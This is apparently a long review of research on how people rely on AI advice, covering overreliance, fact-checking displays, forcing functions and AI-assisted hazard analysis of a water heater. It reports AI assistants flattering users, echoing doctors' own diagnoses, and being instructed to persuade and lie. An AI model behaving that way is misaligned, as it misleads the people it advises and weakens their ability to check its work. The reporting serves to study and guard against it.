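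An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), tested AI assistance only on questions where the model was unsure. People saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second change could be due to chance. People therefore gained mainly by adopting good suggestions, and there was no sign that they caught fewer errors. Assistance may do less harm when the model is unsure, but the test had only 122 items.

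### Limits of the comparison

Shi and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, so the results may not hold for trained analysts. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some of the difference between conditions could come from who signed up for which study.

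Each kind of help also came from only one model, because the budget was limited. If subtasks look better than candidate answers, the reason could be the method or the difference between Gemini and Sonnet. The catch rate is based on errors in the models' standalone answers, which did not always match the advice the rater saw.

Averaged across the datasets, individual raters' accuracy on the model's errors was 12.6 points lower with candidate answers and 10.8 points lower with subtasks. Both confidence intervals are far from zero, so the fall is too large to be sampling noise. A randomised trial would show how much of the fall the assistance caused.

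### Better than people alone, worse than the best of the two

Earlier research had similarly found that AI can help people without the combination improving on the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The second comparison sets a demanding standard, because the higher of two scores can be higher partly by luck.

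Relative ability explained much of the variation. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

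Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the beak doesn't match the species the AI suggested, but few people are good at spotting fake hotel reviews.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. As in studies of older systems, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments test the AI by itself. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, and crowdworkers benefited less than other participants. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents'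 work.

### Looking for errors and finding support

People may miss errors even when they know the model makes them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely and then answered again. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right.

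Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but agreeing with the model's direct answers every time would have given 75%. The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants got 72 of these right (38%), where a coin toss would give 50%. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong.

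Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were not reliably more accurate overall than the other half, but they were more accurate where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test. The result is also hard to reconcile with the finding that Sonnet's candidate answers failed to help. One possible reason is that Sonnet's arguments were strongest for its preferred answer, whereas here the model gave arguments for each side.

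In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 such questions online after reading an answer from GPT-4. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. This group scored 73%, the other group scored 74%, and GPT-4 itself scored 75%. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, could explain this. But the questions were hard for non-experts, who might have reached the same wrong answers without reading GPT-4's first. Only ten people did the research without any AI answer, too few to show which explanation is right.

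### The disappearance of "I don't know"

In a hazard analysis, "I don't know" is a useful entry because someone can then measure the temperature or call the manufacturer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI advice affects such answers. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

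In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI. The next three experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The second figure in each cell of the table is for these participants.

| | AI on request | AI on request, payment rule repeated at every question | AI answer always shown |
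|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, no AI | 17% / 21% | 32% / 41% | 35% / 39% |
| Declined, with AI | 1% / 2% | 2% / 8% | 1% / 7% |
| Correct, no AI | 28% / 33% | 28% / 27% | 27% / 27% |
| Correct, with AI | 10% / 17% | 11% / 16% | 7% / 14% |

Financial incentives made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. With incentives, people asked for the AI's advice less often when it was optional and overrode it more often when it wasn't. In the last two experiments, they also said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected incentives to increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but found no sign of this.

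The AI also gave people false confidence. In the experiment that measured confidence, people working alone averaged 30 out of 100 when no money was at stake. People with AI averaged 76, although they were right only about a third as often as those working alone.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But nobody told the participants that, and most of them had probably used assistants that answer everyday questions well. This payment rule makes an answer worth giving if you think it is more likely right than wrong. The experiments do establish that a confident answer is enough to stop people from saying they don't know. Nobody has tested whether this happens as often when the AI is usually right.

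### Law students checking court files

The best result in favour of assistance comes from the courts. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued, made because the other side never responded. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that it should have refused in 4% of them.

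The researchers built an assistant that checks each file against a list of legal requirements. It first extracts quotations and tables from the file, and software discards any that it cannot find in the original. GPT-4.1 then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the passages, which the reviewer can open on the original page.

Sixty-six law students received training and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, proof of the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt.

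Most of the gain came from fewer wrong rejections. Based on the study's published rates, students working alone wrongly rejected about 140 requirements, compared with about 75 for students using the assistant. Students using the assistant also found more of the 89 real defects, 75 compared with 67, but six of the eight additional defects came from a single requirement. Of the 11 cases with defects serious enough to block the judgment, students found eight without the assistant and nine with it.

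Students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some where students working alone got the answer right. Worledge and colleagues note that court staff have more experience and less time than the students. Both groups also followed a checklist, so the study did not test whether people would notice a problem that wasn't on it.

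### Trials with practising doctors

Experienced professionals also follow wrong advice, though less often than beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

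| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled accuracy under wrong advice, yet the most experienced group still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 practising family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The cases were deliberately hard. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included a correct one in 62.3% of consultations without the AI assistant and 74.6% with it. The gain over ordinary practice may be smaller, because the doctors working alone could not look anything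 up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

When doctors saw a leading suggestion from the assistant that was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. The match was still 38.8% in consultations where the assistant ran in the background and doctors did not see such a suggestion. Doctors and the assistant often make the same mistake independently, so counting every match as overreliance exaggerates the assistant's influence. The remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance.

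In other trials, doctors ignored good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the possible gain.

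*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which 39 doctors cared for 15,965 hospital patients. For a randomly chosen group of patients, the doctors received an AI report on the electrocardiogram, with a warning if the risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. This is strong evidence that AI help can make professionals' work safer. But the system warned of one well-defined danger, so we can infer little from this result about open-ended conversation.

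### Why some studies find too much reliance and others too little

People checking AI answers can both reject good ones and accept bad ones. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right on about 84% of the items that Sonnet got right, but only 21% of those it got wrong. People who can't tell good advice from bad make both mistakes, and which one a study reports depends largely on how often the AI is right.

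| Study | How often the AI was right | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Film details (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Almost never | People accepted wrong answers |
| Mammograms (in *Augmentation or erosion?*) | 28 of the last 40 | People accepted wrong ratings |
| AI oversight (Shi and colleagues) | 65% for Sonnet | Both |
| Court files (Worledge and colleagues) | 87% to 98%, depending on the requirement | Few errors of either kind |
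| Doctors' written cases (in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*) | 16 points above unaided doctors | Doctors left good advice unused |

Researchers could hardly have found too little reliance on AI in the study of film details, because participants received almost no good advice to reject. When the AI is much better than the people using it, as GPT-4o was on ChatBench, people can do worse by rejecting its answer in nearly every disagreement.

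The rate does not explain everything, however. The law students and the doctors with written cases both had a model that was better than they were, but only the students got the full benefit. The students could check a recommendation by reading the sentence it cited, which was faster than searching 55 pages for it. A diagnosis has no such sentence to check, so the doctor has to weigh the whole case again and may reasonably prefer the opinion she already has. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' fact-checking experiments also support showing people evidence they can judge for themselves.

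An explanation is less useful if it only makes the answer sound reasonable. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors shown a biased model response usually kept their first answer or did worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. They often rated these responses poorly, so noticing a problem may not be enough to find the right answer.

Expertise helps people spot errors, as it did for the very experienced radiologists and probably for the people identifying birds. It may also make them more attached to their own view. But beginners underuse AI too. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, yet the models alone often did better still. The researchers attributed this to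 the novices not getting the models' best answers out of them.

Incentives seem to work only when people have a better alternative to relying on the AI. With the film questions, people could improve just by ignoring the AI, so a few cents made a difference. Recchia and colleagues found no effect from a £6 bonus, but it did not reward correct answers. The bonus depended on whether a model that imitated a participant's questioning became at least ten points more accurate, and nobody earned it.

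The second experiment is a better test, because people who joined later could earn $15 for each correct answer. Among those who saw only GPT-4's answer, accuracy was 74% both before and after this change. The instructions changed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, but a bonus wouldn't give people any knowledge of contract law they lacked.

An analyst can use these findings to predict where she is at risk. If she asks the assistant where the design documents give the heater's cut-off temperature, she can open the page and check, as the law students could. If she has never worked with relays and asks whether one could stick closed, she is closer to the people answering questions about Lojban, and more effort or a stricter manager will not help much. She needs a colleague who knows relays, or a test of the relay itself.

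## Choosing what the assistant shows and how it speaks

If the analyst asks whether the water heater's relay could stick closed, the assistant can quote the relay's data sheet, reason from it, give a verdict and state a level of confidence. Whoever sets up the assistant can leave out any of these parts. They can also have it argue both sides, hedge, or wait for the analyst to answer first. Researchers have tested these choices on fact-checking, quiz questions, diagnoses and office writing. None of the experiments below used a hazard list, so the advice for hazard lists is inferred from other tasks.

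### Ten ways to show one fact-check

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the parts of an answer separately at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to real users. Trained raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. A typical claim was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae.

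The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. It ran this process 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and people recruited through Prolific were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it scored only 60.5%, while the majority answer of several people scored 71.3%. Jain and colleagues then looked for the best way to help people with these sentences. One group worked without help, eight each saw a different selection from the AI's output, and one saw two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one.

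| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | about 71% | about 64% | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| The same, with confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
| Verdict and confidence only | about 77% | about 53% | about 67% |
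| Two opposing fact-checks | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages and regression coefficients. One chart in the paper shows an unaided score of 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the other two columns.

### Evidence

Search results with selected quotations were the only display that clearly raised overall accuracy. They raised it by 8 points when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. A person can use a good quotation even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Search results alone made no difference, although people spent the most time on them, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI's selection of quotations.

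The overall gain could still be partly due to chance. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the same unaided group. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong nearly a fifth of the time. They then tested the evidence display again with 264 people, who scored 75.1% individually and 84.5% by majority vote on the 280 sentences.

Combining those majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy across the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same arrangement with unaided people. The gain over the AI alone is substantial, though the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences. It is less certain that the evidence caused the two-point gain over unaided people, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again and may simply have improved. In a later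 round with practised people, the arrangement reached 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

It also depends on an AI whose confidence tracks its accuracy. Shi and colleagues found no such benefit from routing in their oversight tasks.

For an entry already on a hazard list, an analyst can ask the assistant only to quote passages about the relay, with page numbers, from the design documents, maintenance logs and incident reports. This is close to what the fact-checkers did, so it is fairly safe to infer that their results apply here. That inference is much weaker for finding new hazards, because the fact-checkers always had a sentence to check, and an assistant cannot quote a passage about *Legionella* if the documents contain none.

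### Reasoning and verdicts

The fullest displays had the largest effects in both directions. People who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts were 15 points more accurate than unaided people when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong, even though they saw warnings in several places on the screen that the fact-check could be misleading.

It is less clear which part did the harm. Jain and colleagues found statistically significant over-reliance when people saw a verdict with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when they saw a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. But accuracy on cases the AI got wrong also fell in those other groups. The largest of these falls was 0.343 on the log-odds scale, almost the same as the significant fall of 0.356 for a verdict with confidence. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think a verdict alone is safe.

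Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a further comparison, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% among people working without the AI, but people who saw its reasoning and verdicts scored only about 40%.

Whether showing a verdict raises average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with showing evidence alone, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 points when it was wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, the additions would raise average accuracy if the AI was right more than 74% of the time, but people would still catch fewer of its errors.

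Jones and colleagues found that arguments persuade people far more than answers alone. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions. For each student, the researchers picked the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and an assistant then recommended the wrong answer to it. 17% of students switched to the wrong answer when the assistant only stated it, compared with 42% when the assistant could argue for it in a conversation of up to five minutes.

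Arguments also helped people somewhat in telling the assistant's true positions from its false ones. On earlier questions in the same experiment, students who received no feedback accepted 81% of the true positions and 48% of the false ones when they could discuss them. With bare answers, they accepted 25% of the true positions and 32% of the false ones. Seeing the reasoning can therefore help readers who know enough to find flaws in it.

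The effort needed to find the flaw also matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A page reference meets that condition, but an argument that a relay of this type "would normally fail open" may not, because the analyst has to know about relays to judge it.

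On a hazard list, the assistant should hide its "not hazardous" verdicts, because an analyst who wrongly accepts one omits a real hazard. The assistant can still give its reasoning after the analyst has decided. No experiment has tested hiding only one kind of verdict, so this recommendation rests on omissions usually being worse than false hazards.

### Stated confidence

In this experiment, showing a confidence score didn't help people decide when to ignore the AI. The AI's confidence was low for all 280 sentences, and the display labelled even a score of 65% "low". People who saw the AI's verdict marked as low confidence still did worse on the sentences it got wrong than people who saw nothing from the AI. Adding the score to the fullest display changed accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

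Expressing doubt in words may calibrate people's reliance on an assistant better than numbers do. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues as a sign of this. That study examined how phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" affect reliance. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of assistants that ask clarifying questions, also notes that first-person doubt can make people rely less on a model's answers.

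Lower reliance is only an improvement if the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. If an assistant hedges every line of a hazard list, the analyst can't tell which lines to check. In Diemert and Weber's test, ChatGPT used "unlikely" and "no" almost interchangeably. Asking the assistant which missing fact would change its answer is probably more useful than asking how confident it is. For the heater, that fact might be whether the relay has a second contact that reports its true position. The analyst can look this up, but she can do little with "70% confident". This suggestion has not been tested directly.

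### Opposing arguments

Showing people two fact-checks with opposite verdicts prevented over-reliance but did not improve their accuracy. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided people, though the difference could be due to chance. People may have largely ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other display. Jain and colleagues also note that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

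In earlier research, debate between AIs helped the person judging it mainly when the AIs had information that the judge lacked. If this holds for hazard analysis, opposing arguments are most promising when the assistant has read something the analyst hasn't, such as ten years of maintenance logs. The analyst could ask for the best evidence in the logs that a relay sticks, and then for the best evidence that it doesn't. A debate will mostly add text if the question is about a one-page design note that both have read.

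According to *Is That Clear?*, explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Long answers may have the same effect, so an analyst who receives a complete-looking page about relays may never ask about the wiring. Short entries with links to their source passages seem the better default for a hazard list, but none of these experiments varied length while holding the content constant.

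### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later ran a third round with people from the same pool, who now had more fact-checking experience. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%. Showing evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

The AI was still right about these sentences only 60.5% of the time. As people improved, it could correct fewer of their mistakes, and following it was more likely to lead them away from a right answer. A trial with newly trained staff is therefore a poor basis for choosing a display that experienced analysts will use for years.

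A team can repeat the comparison after some months and let experienced analysts switch off the parts that no longer help them. It is uncertain whether the fact-checking results apply to hazard analysis, because the fact-checkers repeated one kind of task, while analysts move between systems. An engineer who has worked on heaters for 20 years may be a beginner on a satellite project.

### Making the analyst answer first

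Some interfaces hold back the AI's advice until the person has done some thinking. Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function. The human-first order described earlier applies the same idea to a whole analysis, but here the software enforces it for each question.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestion in a study of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the first version, people answered alone and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion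 and an explanation immediately, some with a note when the AI was uncertain.

| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step before the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When people were forced to think, their accuracy on meals the AI got wrong more than tripled, but it stayed far below that of people who never saw the AI's advice. Overall accuracy did not improve, because people also used less of the good advice. Their accuracy on meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, calculated from the averages. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out the same trade-off in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In the meal experiment, the three ways of forcing people to think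 did not differ significantly, so the results do not show that answering first works better than a delay.

The forcing step burdened participants only slightly. On a five-point scale, they rated the interfaces that included it as more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but the task as no more difficult. They were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), though this difference could be chance. The drop was clear only among people who enjoy demanding thought, from 3.75 to 3.44. They also benefited most. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11%, while the rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant. A team that chooses its interface by asking its most thoughtful analysts what they like could therefore drop a feature that helps them.

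### Forcing steps with language models

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues at IBM Research had 34 people write ideal answers to employees' questions, using company documents and drafts from a language model. Some drafts contained invented facts. The study tested three forcing designs, one of which made people write their own answer before seeing the draft. The forcing designs improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented facts. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted.

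A multiple-choice question prevents this kind of error, but it is easy to make in a hazard list. An analyst who has correctly written that the thermometer sits inside the tank can paste in the assistant's row stating that it sits at the outlet, leaving both in the list. An answer-first step for hazard lists therefore needs a second step, in which the analyst marks each pair of conflicting entries and decides between them. This inference is stronger than most in this section because the tasks are similar.

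The content of the forcing step also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan for a writing task along with a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without increasing mental effort, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. The researchers warn that combining the two may be ineffective or even harmful.

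For a hazard list, the assistant could similarly ask the analyst what assumptions an entry depends on. If the assistant has written that the controller will detect scalding water, the assumption is that the thermometer measures the water at the tap. What-if questions may work better here than in office writing because analysts are trained in them, but nobody has compared the two.

An approval button is a much weaker step than asking users for an entry of their own, because they can more easily click "approve" without reading. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for literature reviews that stops at three points until the researcher approves the work so far. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 users rated their trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked at 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings are self-reported, and the study did not measure how carefully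 anyone checked.

### Praise and a confident tone

An assistant's tone depends partly on the instructions it is given. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how users rate sycophantic AI, which tends to please the user at the expense of accuracy, researchers instructed one version of an assistant to express as little doubt as possible and another to agree with the user and back down if the user objected. A company that wants satisfied customers could put similar lines into the hidden instructions of an engineering tool, so a safety team should ask its supplier to show it those instructions.

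Jones and colleagues searched 3,563 conversations for tactics associated with successful persuasion. When the assistant disagreed with someone, flattery was associated with about 1.5 times the odds that the person would adopt its answer, and flattery in its first message with about 2.5 times the odds. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so its use may partly reflect how receptive the person already seemed.

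Removing flattery doesn't make an assistant harmless. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, but was still very persuasive. An instruction not to praise the analyst is worth including because it takes no effort, but these findings give no reason to expect it to help much with a hazard list.

### Agreement with the analyst's first view

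A reply that follows the analyst's own idea is a more serious form of sycophancy. The clearest evidence from expert work comes from the trial with 70 doctors, in which GPT-4 repeated the doctors' diagnoses despite an instruction to work independently first. Everett and colleagues also found that its suggested next steps included all of the doctor's own in 52% of cases when it had seen them and in 24% when it had not. They ran this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts.

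*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why this can mislead even someone who reasons correctly. A neutral source draws its examples from the world as it is, while a sycophantic AI draws them from *p(d | h)*, the distribution of examples *d* one would expect if the user's hypothesis *h* were true. The user then treats the sycophantic AI's examples as independent evidence.

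Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the thermometer causes all overheating or only half of it. By Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × p(examples | all) ÷ p(examples | half)

She mentions the thermometer and asks for four examples of overheating, and all four involve the thermometer. If they were a fair sample, they would have probability 1 if the thermometer is the only cause, and (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 if relays and valves cause half of all overheating. Her odds would move from even to 16 to 1, making her 94% sure that the thermometer is the only cause. But an assistant that follows her hint would produce the same four examples in either case.

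In the accompanying experiment, people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. Sycophantic AI made them less likely to find the rule and more confident in their answers. Random sequences that fitted the true rule helped more, because they included examples people did not expect. In an open-ended hazard search, the analyst also most needs examples she would not have thought of, although her search has many answers and the number puzzle had only one.

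An analyst can make the assistant less likely to follow her theory by leaving it out of the question. For example, she can ask "What could make the water at the tap too hot?" instead of "Could a faulty thermometer make the water too hot?" If she has already described her theory, she should ask in a new conversation.

Even if an assistant is sycophantic, analysts who use it may produce similar lists. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with a chatbot made people's choices more alike, contrary to what more than four-fifths of 249 surveyed experts had predicted. If the same happens in hazard analysis, two analysts' lists may agree because both analysts consulted the same assistant, and that agreement would be weak evidence that either list is complete.

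### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to an assistant's record only when they learned the right answers. Their first two experiments show how much this feedback mattered.

The last question each student discussed was one they felt unsure about, and the assistant, GPT-4.5, always argued against their answer. The table shows how often it persuaded them.

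| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students told the right answer each time (123) | Students told nothing (128) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students followed an assistant that had given four wrong answers in a row as readily as one that had been right each time, although they rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Even students who had seen it proved wrong four times usually gave in to it. The third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, confirmed the pattern.

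In the fourth, people recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which, and learned the right answer each time. Across all conversations, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had a track record, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 50%. People seem to trust an AI adviser highly at first, then trust it less when they see it fail.

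Confidence partly protected people who were right from being misled. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when someone was 90% confident in their answer, the AI did about 17 points better arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point, so people who were unsure were about as easy to mislead as to correct.

These assistants were told to persuade, and to lie if necessary, so the rates are too high to apply to an ordinary assistant that makes honest mistakes. But analysts probably need feedback in hazard analysis too, where it is scarce. An analyst who has used an assistant for two years without noticing a problem may never have had the information she needed to notice one. She needs some questions whose answers someone else can confirm soon after she decides, such as whether a relay sticks on the test bench. Where she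 is unsure about part of the system, she should get that confirmation before she lets the assistant change her mind.

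## Carrying out an assisted hazard analysis, step by step

An analyst can carry out an assisted hazard analysis in six steps. She lists unsafe control actions alone, describes the system to the assistant, asks the assistant questions, decides on each suggestion, searches again where neither she nor the assistant listed anything, and gives the result to a second person. Researchers have studied several of these steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

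In the water heater example below, the people and the assistant's answers are fictional. The analyst starts with one hazard, H-1, which is water flowing out of the tank at more than 90 °C.

### Step 1: List unsafe control actions alone

The analyst makes a table with a row for each command in the control diagram and a column for each of the four types of unsafe control action. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses this format for people and software that supervise an AI model, and its entries are a good guide to how specific a cell should be. For example, the timing column for an engineer's commands to the model has one entry for a command that arrives after the model has done the task badly and another for a command that arrives before the model has finished processing.

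The heater has only one command, the enable signal. After 20 minutes, the analyst has UCA-1 from the first section (the controller keeps sending the signal after the water has reached the setpoint) and one more:

*UCA-2: The controller sends the enable signal while the water in the tank is already close to 90 °C [H-1].*

She writes in the "not given" cell that the water stays cold. She saves the file before opening the assistant so that the assistant's framing cannot affect this part of the search. Siddique has people go first for the same reason.

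An analyst may rush this step because she knows the assistant will help. One sign of this is a merged list containing nothing that she alone found. For a single command, that may happen even after a careful search, but across 50 commands it suggests that she hardly searched.

### Step 2: Describe the system in four parts

Diemert and Weber wrote their descriptions to a fixed pattern. They named all the blocks of the control diagram in one sentence, then described each arrow in its own short sentence. They then gave the assumptions and constraints, and finally the hazards. They wrote "dangerous event" instead of "hazard" because the model might have learned other definitions of "hazard".

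| Part | The analyst's description |
|---|---|
| Elements | The system has a controller, a heater, a water tank and a thermometer. |
| Relationships | The controller sends an enable signal to the heater. While the signal lasts, the heater warms the water in the tank. The thermometer sends the temperature inside the tank to the controller. |
| Assumptions | Water enters at 5 to 60 °C. If the heater stays on, it warms the water by 35 degrees. Water leaves the tank as fast as it enters. |
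| Hazards | It is a dangerous event if water hotter than 90 °C leaves the tank. |

She leaves out Diemert and Weber's closing sentence, which ruled out other dangerous events, because she wants to hear about any others. She also leaves out her own list and her suspicions about the thermometer.

The most common mistake at this step is leaving out an arrow or a condition. Before asking anything, she can count the arrows in the diagram and the sentences in the second part. She should go back to the description whenever an answer mentions a component that is not in the diagram or relies on behaviour that nobody wrote down.

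### Step 3: Ask one question at a time, then ask what is missing

Diemert and Weber combined each command with each hazard and each of six guide phrases: provided, not provided, too early, too late, stopped too soon and applied too long. For the heater, this gives six questions. A system with ten commands and five hazards would need 300, so a team may have to start with the commands that could kill someone. The six phrases don't cover commands given in the wrong order, so the analyst should add that case if the system has more than one command.

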